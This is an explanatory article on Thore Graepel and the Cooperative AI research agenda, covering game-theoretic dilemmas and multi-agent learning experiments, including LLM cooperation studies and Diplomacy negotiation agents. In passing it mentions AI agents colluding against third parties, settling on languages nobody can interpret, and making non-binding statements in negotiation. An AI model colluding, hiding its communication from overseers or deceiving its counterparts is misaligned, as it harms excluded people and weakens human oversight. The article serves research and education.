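# Thore Graepel and the Cooperative AI research agenda

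## Who Thore Graepel is and what Cooperative AI means

Thore Graepel is a machine-learning researcher who helped build AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He also co-wrote the two papers that launched Cooperative AI, the study of how AI can help people and machines reach arrangements that make them jointly better off. The field is based on the observation that when owners' interests conflict, two AI systems can each do exactly what their owners want and still produce a result that neither owner likes.

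### Graepel's career

Graepel trained as a physicist, took a doctorate in machine learning in 2001 and joined Microsoft Research in Cambridge in 2003, according to a biography from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit on whose board he sat. His best-known product at Microsoft is TrueSkill, which ranks players on the Xbox Live gaming service and matches them with opponents. He also studied how well a computer can predict people's private attributes from the digital records they leave behind. He became known in data privacy for this work, according to *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees* (Norman and Hammond, 2025).

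He then moved to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, where he led a research group, worked on AlphaGo and published widely on multi-agent learning, the study of how several AI systems learn alongside one another. He has also held a part-time chair of machine learning at University College London alongside his other jobs. He left DeepMind for a time to work at Altos Labs, a company that tries to reverse disease by rejuvenating cells. By October 2025 he was back at DeepMind, leading a team on "post-AGI futures", or what the world might look like once artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) exists.

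He left again in the summer of 2026. That October he launched Metis Reasoning, a London start-up that wants AI to keep an explicit record of what it knows and the evidence for it (Butcher, 2026, *AlphaGo co-creator comes out of stealth with startup to kill hallucinations*). Butcher adds that Graepel is still at University College London. His three co-founders come from biotechnology, robotics and AI consulting (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-DeepMind researcher Thore Graepel launches London AI lab Metis Reasoning*).

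None of this work appears to be about cooperation. Graepel's formal tie to the field is a seat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds cooperative AI research. Norman and Hammond, then the charity's managing director and research director, announced his appointment on 30 October 2025. In mid-November the charity's home page still carried a notice welcoming him, but it described him as a Google DeepMind scientist, so it is weak evidence that anyone had checked whether the notice was current. The charity listed him as a trustee in May 2026, and its announcements up to September 2026 include no resignation, so he probably still serves.

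### How the agenda began

The founding document is *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a long paper by Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020). Its first draft dates from August 2019, and the finished version, dated 15 December 2020, was contributed to a workshop on the subject at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Of the eight authors, Allan Dafoe was then at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI and the other seven were at DeepMind, one of them (Kate Larson) jointly with the University of Waterloo in Canada. Graepel is listed last. The paper doesn't attribute particular claims to particular authors, so its claims belong to all eight.

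Dafoe, Larson, Graepel and Yoram Bachrach published a shorter statement, "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground", in the journal *Nature* on 4 May 2021, with two new co-authors, Gillian Hadfield and Eric Horvitz. Its central claim, according to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), is that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research. If that is right, it needs deliberate research and funding.

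The same comment announced a funder for the research, the Cooperative AI Foundation, which started with a $15 million commitment from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit concerned with the quality of life of future generations. The foundation now credits the money to Macroscopic Ventures. It has had close links with the leading AI companies. Its 2024 accounts show that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was a trustee until March 2025.

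The Cooperative AI Foundation now funds research and doctoral fellowships, and runs seminars and a summer school. According to its *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026), the foundation and its partners offered up to $10 million in June 2026 for research on the risks of large numbers of interacting AI agents deployed by different actors. Individual grants were for up to $300,000 or up to $1 million.

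### Games, payoffs and equilibria

The agenda's vocabulary comes from game theory. A game is any situation in which each party's outcome depends on the others' actions as well as its own. Each party, or player, chooses a strategy. Each combination of strategies gives every player a payoff, a number for how much that player likes the result, counting everything the player cares about. An equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

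Suppose Alice and Bob each have an AI email assistant, and the assistants have to arrange a meeting. Each assistant can share all the hours its user is free, or only the user's favourite. If both share all the hours, they find one that suits both people tolerably well. If both share only the favourite, the hours do not match and there is no meeting. If only one shares all the hours, the meeting is set for the other user's favourite. The user whose assistant shared everything would rather not have met at all, but the assistant has already offered that hour and cannot take it back.

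Dafoe and colleagues use the payoffs below for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the most famous game in the literature. Alice's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Bob's assistant discloses | Bob's assistant withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice's assistant discloses** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Alice's assistant withholds** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If Bob's assistant discloses, Alice gets 1 if hers also discloses and 1.5 if it withholds. If Bob's assistant withholds, Alice gets −0.5 if hers discloses and 0 if it withholds. Alice therefore does better if her assistant withholds, whatever Bob's does, and the same is true for Bob. The only equilibrium, where neither assistant can do better by changing its choice alone, is for both to withhold. Both users then get 0, although each would get 1 if both assistants disclosed. Games with this structure are called social dilemmas. Each player does better by defecting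 (here, withholding), but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

Social dilemmas are one kind of mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Mixed-motive games fall between games of pure common interest, where anything that raises one player's payoff raises everyone's, and games of pure conflict, where one player's gain is always another's loss. Graepel's most celebrated work was on Go, a game of pure conflict in which the players have no reason to cooperate.

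Pure conflict is rare among the simplest games. Dafoe and colleagues consider games with two players who have two options each, and keep only each player's ranking of the four possible results. There are 24 ways to rank four results, so there are 24 × 24 = 576 pairs of rankings. Relabelling either player's options does not change the game, so this total counts each game four times, and there are 144 distinct games. Each ranking has one exact reverse, so the players rank the results in opposite order in 24 of the 576 pairs, or 6 of the 144 games. In another 6 games the rankings are identical, and the remaining 132 are mixed. Pure conflict is rarer still with three players, since two of them can usually gain by joining forces, if only against the third.

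Counting the games in a catalogue doesn't show how often each one comes up in life, and the authors say only that they believe pure conflict is rare in the real world. Their belief is plausible, because even enemies at war usually share an interest in avoiding some outcomes.

AI researchers had nevertheless given pure conflict considerable attention. Dafoe and colleagues sorted papers by keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma", a method they admit is rough, and then looked at which fields cited which papers. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, about 10–15% of citations to multi-agent work went to papers on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics.

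The preference has a sound mathematical basis. In a two-player game of pure conflict, where the payoffs sum to zero, each player can compute a strategy that guarantees a certain result against any opponent, and the pair of such strategies is also an equilibrium. Neither player needs to guess what the other is like. In a mixed-motive game, such a guarantee can be worth very little. Alice's assistant can guarantee her at least 0 by withholding, but if Bob's assistant also plays safe, both users get 0.

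Experiments in this field mostly use reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs do this at once in a shared environment, so each one's reward depends on what the others are learning to do. The rewards serve as payoffs. An assistant trained this way on many one-off meetings like the one above, with only its own user's payoff as reward, would very likely learn to withhold.

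### What counts as Cooperative AI

Dafoe and colleagues define Cooperative AI as AI research that tries to help individuals, both humans and machines, "find ways to improve their joint welfare". They wanted a precise definition because they feared that the term would otherwise come to include related areas such as aligned AI, trustworthy AI and beneficial AI. In their account, players cooperate when they take a mutually beneficial set of actions and a worse set was possible. For example, moving Alice and Bob from payoffs of 0 each to 1 each counts as cooperation, but moving them to 1.5 and −0.5 does not, because Bob ends up worse off.

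The authors say that the problem is relatively well defined for any given situation and set of agents. That seems a little optimistic. Often several agreements would be better for both Alice and Bob than no deal, with some favouring Alice and others Bob, and the definition does not determine which to choose. The result also depends on which agents are included. If two shops agree to keep prices high, they improve the joint welfare of a set containing only the shops, but not necessarily of one that includes their customers. The authors list collusion among the possible downsides of their programme.

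Cooperative AI draws mostly on older ideas. Researchers on multi-agent systems had studied negotiation, auctions and teamwork for decades, and Sarit Kraus argued in 1997 for more work on mixed motives. Dafoe and colleagues propose the new field in the hope that people in these scattered areas, and in economics, biology and political science, will make more progress if they share a vocabulary and a common problem. They group the abilities that cooperation requires into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They also argue for starting early, because cooperation relies on inherited norms and protocols, and a poor convention may be hard to replace once many deployed AI systems follow it.

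### Vertical and horizontal coordination

Cooperative AI is most easily confused with alignment, the effort to make an AI agent want what its principal intends. A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. Dafoe and colleagues call the problem between a principal and its agent vertical, because the principal's wishes take priority. They call the problem between two principals, or between agents acting for them, horizontal, because neither principal has priority over the other. They consider these horizontal problems central to Cooperative AI.

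The example of Alice and Bob shows that aligning AI assistants with their users need not make the assistants cooperate with each other. Both assistants are perfectly aligned, in that each pursues only its user's goals and does not deceive its user, yet they fail to arrange the meeting. Making them more faithful would not help, because serving a user faithfully in this game means withholding.

Payoffs count everything a player cares about, so the table is wrong for a decent person who would not want an assistant to behave like this. If Alice cares about Bob's convenience or her own reputation, her payoff for withholding should be lower than 1.5. If it is below 1, and Bob's is too, disclosure by both becomes an equilibrium. The example therefore shows only that aligned agents can end up in such traps when their principals' interests conflict in this way, which probably happens sometimes.

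Alignment researchers study how to give an agent the right preferences, while Cooperative AI researchers take those preferences as given and study what agents can achieve together. Once alignment succeeds, a person and their agent have purely common interests, which is the extreme of the range where cooperation is comparatively easy. The two fields overlap in practice. The 2020 paper draws on alignment research, particularly methods for learning what people prefer, because an agent that misunderstands its principal's preferences is unlikely to negotiate a good deal on the principal's behalf.

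Dafoe and colleagues expected the horizontal problem to grow as AI improved, because the two agents would take over the bargaining from the two people. As of mid-2026, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation, most cases still involve teams of agents run by a single actor, and ecosystems of agents with different principals are only beginning to emerge, so the foundation's case for funding the work now is partly a forecast.

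### Whose welfare, and who cooperates

Dafoe and colleagues distinguish two perspectives from which someone could help Alice and Bob. From the individual perspective, the company that makes Alice's assistant would try to help one party achieve its goals among others, usually by improving that party's skills. From the planner perspective, the operator of a calendar service that both assistants use would aim for the welfare of a whole population, usually through rules, policies and shared mechanisms.

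Suppose the operator can detect withholding and charges the user for it. With a charge of 0.75, withholding earns Alice 0.75 instead of 1.5 if Bob's assistant discloses, and −0.75 instead of 0 if it does not. Disclosing earns her 1 and −0.5 in those cases, so it is now better in both. Any charge above 0.5 has this effect, and nobody pays it, because both assistants disclose. The maker of a single assistant could not have achieved this by making its own product disclose more, because Alice would have been left with −0.5 when Bob's assistant withheld.

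A planner must choose a definition of social welfare before trying to improve it, and must know enough about the individuals to predict how they will respond. Dafoe and colleagues think that any cooperative problem benefits from both the individual's and the planner's perspectives, and that a really capable individual would be able to see the group's situation as a planner does.

Dafoe and colleagues also distinguish cooperation between machines, between people and machines, and among people with AI's help, and they expect each to go differently. Machines can exchange far more information than people can and may stick more closely to rational calculation, but they may also settle on languages and solutions that nobody can interpret. Skill at cooperating with machines may not carry over to cooperating with people, or vice versa. For example, self-driving cars that coped well with other autonomous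 vehicles have struggled with human drivers who assert themselves by inching forward at a junction.

When people cooperate with each other, AI may be only a tool, such as a translation program or a system for group decisions, and the preferences at stake are all human. Even then, its effects are hard to predict, because early studies suggest that adding an artificial agent to a human group can substantially change how its members behave towards one another.

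## Four abilities that cooperation needs

Alice and Bob can fail to cooperate even when both would gain from it. They may misjudge what the other wants, have no way to talk, be unable to make a believable promise, or live under rules that reward the wrong behaviour. Dafoe and colleagues match these failures with four abilities (understanding, communication, commitment and institutions), which they illustrate with games small enough to work through by hand. The first three abilities belong mostly to individual agents, while institutions belong to the group. In the tables of games below, Alice chooses the row, Bob chooses the column, and Alice's payoff comes first.

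### Understanding

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* defines an agent as having understanding when its behaviour adequately accounts for the consequences of its actions, what others will do, and the beliefs and preferences behind their actions. This doesn't require deliberate thought, because evolution or trial-and-error training can also fit an agent's behaviour to the agents around it.

Suppose Alice and Bob are researchers who must each choose a problem to work on, C or D. Alice is happy with either, as long as Bob works on it too. Bob prefers C whatever Alice does, and would like her to join him. The paper calls this a one-sided assurance game.

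| | Bob works on C | Bob works on D |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice works on C** | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| **Alice works on D** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

If Alice thinks Bob will choose C with probability p, she expects p − 0.1(1 − p) from C and 1 − p from D. C is better for her when p is above 1.1/2.1, or about 52%. If she knows nothing about Bob and treats his two choices as equally likely, she expects 0.45 from C and 0.5 from D, so she chooses D. Bob chooses C, which gives him more than D whatever she does. Alice gets 0 and Bob gets 0.5, when they could have had 1 each.

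Once Alice knows Bob's payoffs, she can predict that he will choose C, and she chooses it too. Bob has no reason to hide his preferences in this game, but a buyer haggling over a price often does. People may also not know their own preferences well enough to state them, so an AI agent acting for them may have to infer those preferences from their behaviour.

More understanding can make agents less cooperative. Suppose the two email assistants from the previous section play their Prisoner's Dilemma exactly ten times, and both know it. In round ten, there are no later rounds to influence, so both withhold. Both can predict this, so neither expects disclosing in round nine to make the other disclose in round ten, and both withhold in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to round eight, and so on back to the first round. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* gives this argument,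 known as backward induction, for a game of 20 rounds.

Each step back requires another layer of knowledge about what the other player knows. Dafoe and colleagues point out that the argument cannot fully undo cooperation if those layers run out before it reaches round one. Two players who reason less deeply could therefore earn close to 10 each over the ten rounds, while two perfect reasoners would earn 0.

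Few real players seem to follow the argument to its end. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 language models in games that included ten-round dilemmas of known length. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time up to the ninth, but never in the tenth, as if it had taken only the first step of the argument. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated at all, as the theory predicts, but Affonso thinks it treated each round as a separate decision, which would require no working backwards.

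Deliberation may also reduce cooperation in one-off dilemmas. In some experiments, people gave more to a common pot when they had to decide quickly. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) reports that the cooperation rate of GPT-4o, an older model, fell by about 60% when it reasoned in five or six steps, and *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) links reasoning to less cooperation in repeated games. But reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that recent models consistently defected in one-off dilemmas whether or not they reasoned first. The researchers had told each model to maximise its own points, and defection is the way to do that in a one-off dilemma.

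### Communication

In some games, players can know each other's payoffs perfectly and still not know what to do. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone.

| | Bob hunts stag | Bob hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice hunts stag** | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
| **Alice hunts hare** | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

Alice and Bob are in equilibrium if both hunt stag or both hunt hare. If Alice thinks Bob will hunt stag with probability q, she expects q − 1.2(1 − q) from hunting stag and 0 from hunting hare. Stag has the higher expected payoff only if q is above 1.2/2.2, or about 55%. Alice can't tell from Bob's payoffs whether he will hunt stag, because his best choice depends on what he expects her to do.

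An announcement can supply the missing confidence. If Alice says "stag" and Bob believes her, his best reply is to hunt stag, which gives her a reason to do as she said. She also has no motive to lie, since a hare is worth 0 to her whatever Bob does. But if a hare were worth more to her when Bob hunted stag, she might say "stag" while planning to hunt hare.

The announcement also needs common ground, which Stalnaker (2002) describes as the background information that people in a conversation presume they share. At a minimum, Alice and Bob must use the word "stag" for the same thing. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Ken and Maggy agree to meet at the British Museum at noon. For the meeting to be common ground, each must expect it, and must also presume that they both expect it and that they both presume this. Common ground matters in the Stag Hunt because Bob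 will hunt stag only if he is confident that Alice will, and her decision depends in turn on her confidence in him.

Common ground takes effort to build but makes later communication easier, so the right amount depends on the task. Dafoe and colleagues compare scuba divers, who manage with a few unambiguous hand signs, with users of American Sign Language, which is as flexible and ambiguous as speech. Delay also matters. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, some diplomatic messages took more than 12 hours to process, and the United States and the Soviet Union later set up a hotline.

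Talk is much less useful when interests conflict. In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each wants the other to swerve.

| | Bob swerves | Bob drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice swerves** | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| **Alice drives straight** | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

If Alice convinces Bob that she will drive straight, he swerves. His swerving raises her payoff from 0 to 1.5 if she does drive straight, and from 0.5 to 1 if she was planning to swerve. She therefore has a reason to say "straight" whatever she intends, and Bob has a reason to ignore her. If both ignore what they hear, the game is the same as if they couldn't talk. In the only equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each drives straight half the time, they crash one time in four, and each has an expected payoff of 0.75.

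Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that are free to send and bind nobody. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) explain that, in standard theory, there can be an equilibrium in which messages carry no information, but messages can be informative when the players' interests are close enough. They then had four small language models exchange a sentence before each round of several games, including the Stag Hunt, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game with the same ranking of payoffs as Chicken. In every game, the share of rounds in which both models cooperated rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, which is more than the theory would suggest for the games of conflict. However, two of the four models switched actions in almost every round without messages, so the messages may have helped more by steadying erratic play than by revealing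 intentions.

Evidence that is hard to fake may persuade listeners who have reason to doubt plain words. A good grade in a demanding course is the usual example, because a student without the ability would have to work too hard to earn it. Dafoe and colleagues suggest tamper-proof recordings from a self-driving car's sensors as a technical equivalent.

### Commitment

In the email assistants' Prisoner's Dilemma, neither understanding nor communication helps. Even if both assistants know all the payoffs and promise to disclose their users' free hours, each does better by breaking its promise.

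Commitment is the ability to make promises or threats that others have reason to believe. It usually takes a commitment device, which either changes the agent's incentives, as a penalty for breach does, or removes options, as when an invading general burns the boats so that the army cannot retreat. What the agent commits to also matters. Here are Bob's payoffs under three policies for Alice's assistant:

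| What Alice's assistant does | Bob's payoff if his assistant discloses | Bob's payoff if his assistant withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no commitment, and withholds | −0.5 | 0 |
| Commits to disclosing whatever happens | 1 | 1.5 |
| Commits to disclosing if and only if Bob's does | 1 | 0 |

The commitment to disclose whatever happens only makes Alice easy to exploit. The commitment in the last row solves the problem because it is conditional on Bob's choice, so Bob now has to choose between payoffs of 1 and 0. His assistant discloses, and Alice also gets 1.

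To keep this promise, Alice's assistant must be able to react to what Bob's assistant does. For example, a calendar service could hold both sets of hours and release them only once both were complete. If both assistants made the same conditional promise, they could keep it by both disclosing or by both withholding, so they would also need a rule for getting started. A group of US states has adopted such a rule by promising to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states make the same promise.

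Dafoe and colleagues also distinguish unilateral commitments, which one party can make alone, from multilateral ones, which need the consent of several. A large firm that invests heavily in a technical standard makes a unilateral, unconditional commitment. This is probably the easiest kind, since it requires only an action that is hard to reverse. Unilateral conditional commitments are harder, because the party must bind itself to a pattern of behaviour. They think that most conditional commitments in society may be multilateral, with legal contracts as the standard example. AI agents might also make commitments by putting up their reputations as collateral, handing a decision to a trusted third party, or using hardware and software that carry out an agreement automatically.

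The ability to commit can backfire when both players have it. In Chicken, if only Alice can lock her steering wheel, she locks it, and Bob sees this and swerves, so she gets 1.5 and he gets 0.5. If both lock their wheels at the same moment, they crash and get 0 each.

Rational drivers would not necessarily avoid this. Suppose each decides whether to lock without seeing the other's decision. If neither locks, they play the silent game, worth 0.75 each. In the symmetric equilibrium, each locks with probability 60%. If Bob does this, Alice expects 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 from locking and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.6 from not locking, so she can't do better than following the same policy. The drivers now crash 40% of the time instead of 25%, and each expects 0.6 instead of 0.75. With a device that needed both drivers' consent, they could bind themselves to swerving and get 1 each.

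### Institutions

Dafoe and colleagues define institutions as the shared beliefs, norms and rules that determine which game people are playing. The simplest are conventions, patterns of behaviour that everyone wants to follow as long as others do. Driving on the left is a convention in Britain, where nobody gains by driving on the right. Norms add informal rewards and punishments, such as praise or exclusion, where people would otherwise be tempted to defect. Formal rules go further by assigning roles, powers and penalties, as in a constitution or court system.

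A norm can grow into a formal rule. For example, users of a file-sharing network may begin by refusing to share with people who don't share, and the network's operator may later write software that slows downloads for those people. Under a norm, people may leave punishment to others because it usually has some downside for the punisher. Such software avoids this problem.

A group can also change the game by making sure that the same players meet again. Suppose the assistants play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, with no known last round, and both follow the strategy "cooperate until the other defects, then always defect". Let δ be the weight that each player gives to the next round compared with this one. It can reflect impatience or the chance that there will be a next round.

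If both keep cooperating, each earns 1 + δ + δ² + …, or 1/(1 − δ). An assistant that defects gets 1.5 at once and 0 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1.5, which means δ ≥ 1/3. The threat is also believable because, once both are defecting, an assistant that cooperated alone would get −0.5 instead of 0. The pair of strategies is therefore subgame perfect, meaning it remains an equilibrium after any history of play, including one in which an assistant has defected. The drawback is that a single mistake ends cooperation for good.

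Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, is more forgiving. Dafoe and colleagues give it as an example of a subgame-perfect equilibrium in the repeated game, but with their payoffs this is true only when δ is exactly 1/3. If Bob's assistant defects once and Alice's retaliates, as tit-for-tat requires, the two take turns defecting and her payoffs alternate between 1.5 and −0.5. If her assistant keeps cooperating instead, she gets 1 in every round. Above 1/3 she does better without retaliating, so the threat to retaliate isn't believable. Below 1/3 she does better by defecting against tit-for-tat than by cooperating with it. Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988), in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved the general condition and called such an equilibrium "accidental". Tit-for-tat can still be a good strategy in practice,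 partly because other players find it easy to recognise.

An institution that makes cooperation possible does not guarantee it. If each assistant expects the other to defect in every round, defecting is still the best reply, however much they care about the future. Tewolde and colleagues proved that four institutions can each support any outcome that all the players prefer to some equilibrium of the original game: repetition, reputation systems, mediators to whom players can delegate their choice, and contracts for payments between players. For repetition and reputation, the result holds when further rounds are likely enough. But in the social dilemmas they study, everyone defecting is still an equilibrium too.

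They then tested these arrangements on six language models in four social dilemmas, scaling payoffs so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The models averaged 0.07 with no arrangement, 0.59 with repetition, 0.70 with mediators and 0.80 with contracts. Reputation did worse than the other arrangements, at 0.32 when models saw a partner's record and 0.23 when they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts spell out the new incentives, whereas an agent has to interpret a reputation. He also warns that the team tested only one or two versions of each arrangement, so the ranking may not hold for others.

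Mechanism design is the field of economics that studies how to write rules so that self-interested people produce a good result, ideally by telling the truth. The classic example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose an hour in a meeting room is worth £10 to Alice. If Bob bids £7 and she honestly bids £10, she gets the room for £7 and gains £3. Bidding £8 would not lower the price, and bidding £6 would lose her the room. If Bob bids £12, she can win only by bidding more, and would then pay £12 for something worth £10 to her. No bidder can do better than to bid what the room is worth to them, so the room goes to the person who values it most. The language models in Affonso's experiment came close to bidding honestly in auctions of this type.

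This auction works because bidders can pay money, but designers can't reward honesty in every setting. Designers also need enough control to set the rules. *Cooperative Infrastructure*, part of an online course from the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out that an authority with that control may not exist or may not want to promote cooperation. Agents from rival companies may then have to rely on norms they enforce themselves. A central body could still help by issuing verifiable identities, so agents could refuse to deal with strangers or known cheats.

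## What experiments with learning agents found

Cooperating is a single choice in the payoff tables of the previous section, but elsewhere it usually takes many steps, which an agent has to learn while the agents around it are learning too. Between 2017 and 2022, Graepel and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, published several experiments on this problem. He is the last author of the first four papers below and the seventh of eight authors on the Diplomacy paper.

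These experiments belong to an earlier period of AI research. In the first four, the agents were small neural networks that could not use language. They began with no knowledge and learned by trial and error in worlds resembling old video games.

### Scarcity and network size

For *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues built two games for pairs of agents. In Gathering, the agents collect apples, which are worth 1 point each and grow back after a delay. They can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. This earns no points directly but leaves all the apples to the shooter. The researchers varied how fast apples grew back and how long a hit agent stayed out, trained the agents for 40 million steps, and measured how often they fired. Agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce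 or absences were long, and less so when apples were plentiful.

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase one prey. When either catches it, each wolf nearby gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. Increasing the bonus for joint captures led the wolves to hunt together more, and so did widening the area that counted as nearby.

The researchers then treated agents from the mild settings as cooperators and agents from the harsh ones as defectors, played them against each other, and entered the average scores in a two-by-two payoff table. Most of the social dilemmas they found in Gathering were Prisoner's Dilemmas, as were some versions of Wolfpack, so by the standards of the previous section they count as the same game.

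Agents with larger networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to which behaviour is harder to learn in each game. Hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and hunting as a pair is harder than hunting alone, so extra capacity helped agents defect in Gathering and cooperate in Wolfpack. More patient agents defected more in both games, even though patience helps to sustain cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In Gathering, this is probably because knocking out a rival benefits an agent only later.

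The networks had two layers of 32 units, and each agent treated the other as part of the environment, without reasoning about how it would respond. The researchers say their model covers only the part of cooperation that comes from habit. The model is therefore weak evidence about what an agent that plans ahead would do when resources are scarce.

### Twelve agents in one orchard

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), Perolat, Beattie and colleagues gave twelve agents a shared orchard that they could deplete. At each step, an empty spot with more than four apples nearby had a 10% chance of growing another. With one or two apples nearby the chance was 1%, and with none it was zero until the orchard reset after 1,000 steps. Agents could again fire a beam, which this time removed its target for 25 steps.

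For about the first 900 rounds of training, the agents wandered and apples stayed plentiful. The agents then became good at harvesting and stripped the orchard about halfway through each round. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random. A single agent on its own map had learned to harvest sustainably, so competition caused the depletion.

After about 1,500 rounds the harvest began to recover, and it eventually rose slightly above its original level, because the agents had learned to shoot each other with a beam. This always kept some of them out of the game, so fewer were picking apples and the trees could regrow. When the researchers disabled the beam, agents often exhausted the orchard before the round ended.

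This is a poor form of cooperation. In a related experiment, the researchers compared agents that used the beam with agents that didn't. Late in training, an agent always earned more by using the beam, so in equilibrium all twelve used it, although the group earned the most when seven did not. Where walls made part of the orchard easy to defend, the first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the apples for a long time. Perolat and colleagues point out that people in this position would bargain, build consensus or appeal to officials, which their agents could not do.

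### Guilt and envy

A different approach is to change what the agents want. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a formula from behavioural economics in which unequal rewards are unpleasant in themselves. With N agents, agent i receives

rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where rᵢ is its own reward and the sums run over all the other agents. The α term penalises having less than others, which the researchers compare to envy, and the β term penalises having more, which they compare to guilt. Their best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Suppose one of five agents has 10 apples and the others have 6 each. At those values, guilt costs the leader 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, while envy costs each of the others 5/4 × 4 = 5. In the experiments, the agents compared running totals of recent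 rewards, because apples arrive at different times.

The researchers tried this with groups of five agents in two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, and each agent does better if another does the clearing. In Harvest, apples regrow much as they did in the shared orchard. In both games, an agent can fine another, in which case it loses 1 point and the target loses 50. Ordinary selfish agents did badly in both games.

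Guilt worked in Cleanup. When all five agents in a group had it, two settled into cleaning and the group's harvest was large. Envy didn't help there, because fining a shirker doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent could preserve the orchard by fining those who took too much. These fines were so heavy that they consumed a huge share of the group's gains.

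Both effects disappeared when the researchers delayed the feelings, so guilt and envy seem to work by making overuse unpleasant at once. The real harm comes too late for an agent to connect it with what it did. Hughes and colleagues built these feelings in, so the experiment can't show that agents would develop them unaided. The researchers also found that selfish agents could exploit guilty ones, so guilt worked only when nearly all the agents in the group felt it.

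### Unfamiliar partners

The agents in all these studies had trained together, and an agent may cooperate well with partners it trained with but badly with others. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) tested how well agents do with unfamiliar partners. They give the example of a maker of self-driving cars, which can't know in advance whether its cars will mostly meet one another, human drivers or a competitor's cars.

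Melting Pot has 21 game worlds, including versions of Cleanup, the shared orchard and the Stag Hunt. Researchers train a group of agents in one world, then stop the learning and place some of them among agents they did not train with, whose behavior may be new to them. There are about 85 such tests. One kind fills the world with copies of a single agent to see what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

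The researchers compared three learning methods, each in a selfish version and a "prosocial" version whose agents shared their rewards during training. Overall, the prosocial agents did worse. In the Stag Hunt world, two of the prosocial versions matched their selfish counterparts in training but scored closer to random play among strangers. They had only met cooperators in training, and defectors could exploit them. In Cleanup, however, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random. Strangers also usually earned more when they met prosocial agents. Leibo and colleagues conclude that to do well on these tests, agents will need to be able to act selfishly or generously depending on the situation.

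Some of the failures probably reflect weak learning more than weak cooperation. In the two cooking worlds, no agent beat random play even in training. The unfamiliar players were trained programs too, so the tests give little evidence of how the agents would do with people. The suite also left out language.

### Negotiation in Diplomacy

None of these agents could make agreements, which are central to the board game Diplomacy. Seven players fight over a map of Europe, each trying to own most of the provinces marked as supply centres. They all move at once, and one player's army can support another's, so players who coordinate are much stronger. They normally talk before every move, but they don't have to do what they say.

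Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, started with agents that had learned to play by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning, but could not communicate. They kept the agents' playing skill fixed and added one of two ways of making agreements, both limited to the coming turn:

- Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, two agents can agree only on peace, meaning that neither will attack the other's provinces. The agreement takes effect if both propose it.
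- Under the Propose-Choose protocol, an agent can offer each of the others one contract that fixes every move the two will make. Each agent then chooses one contract from those it has offered or received, and two agents have a deal only if they choose the same one.

To judge a contract, an agent simulates the next turn many times with and without it, and estimates each player's chance of winning from the resulting positions. Under Propose-Choose, it then looks for the contract with the highest product of the two sides' gains, known as the Nash bargaining solution. Suppose two players each have a 10% chance of winning without a deal. A contract that raised their chances to 14% and 11% would score 4 × 1 = 4, and one that raised both to 12.5% would score 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. The total gain is the same, but the agent would prefer the second contract, which its partner is more likely to accept. The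 estimate of what happens without a deal also accounts for deals that either side could make with other players.

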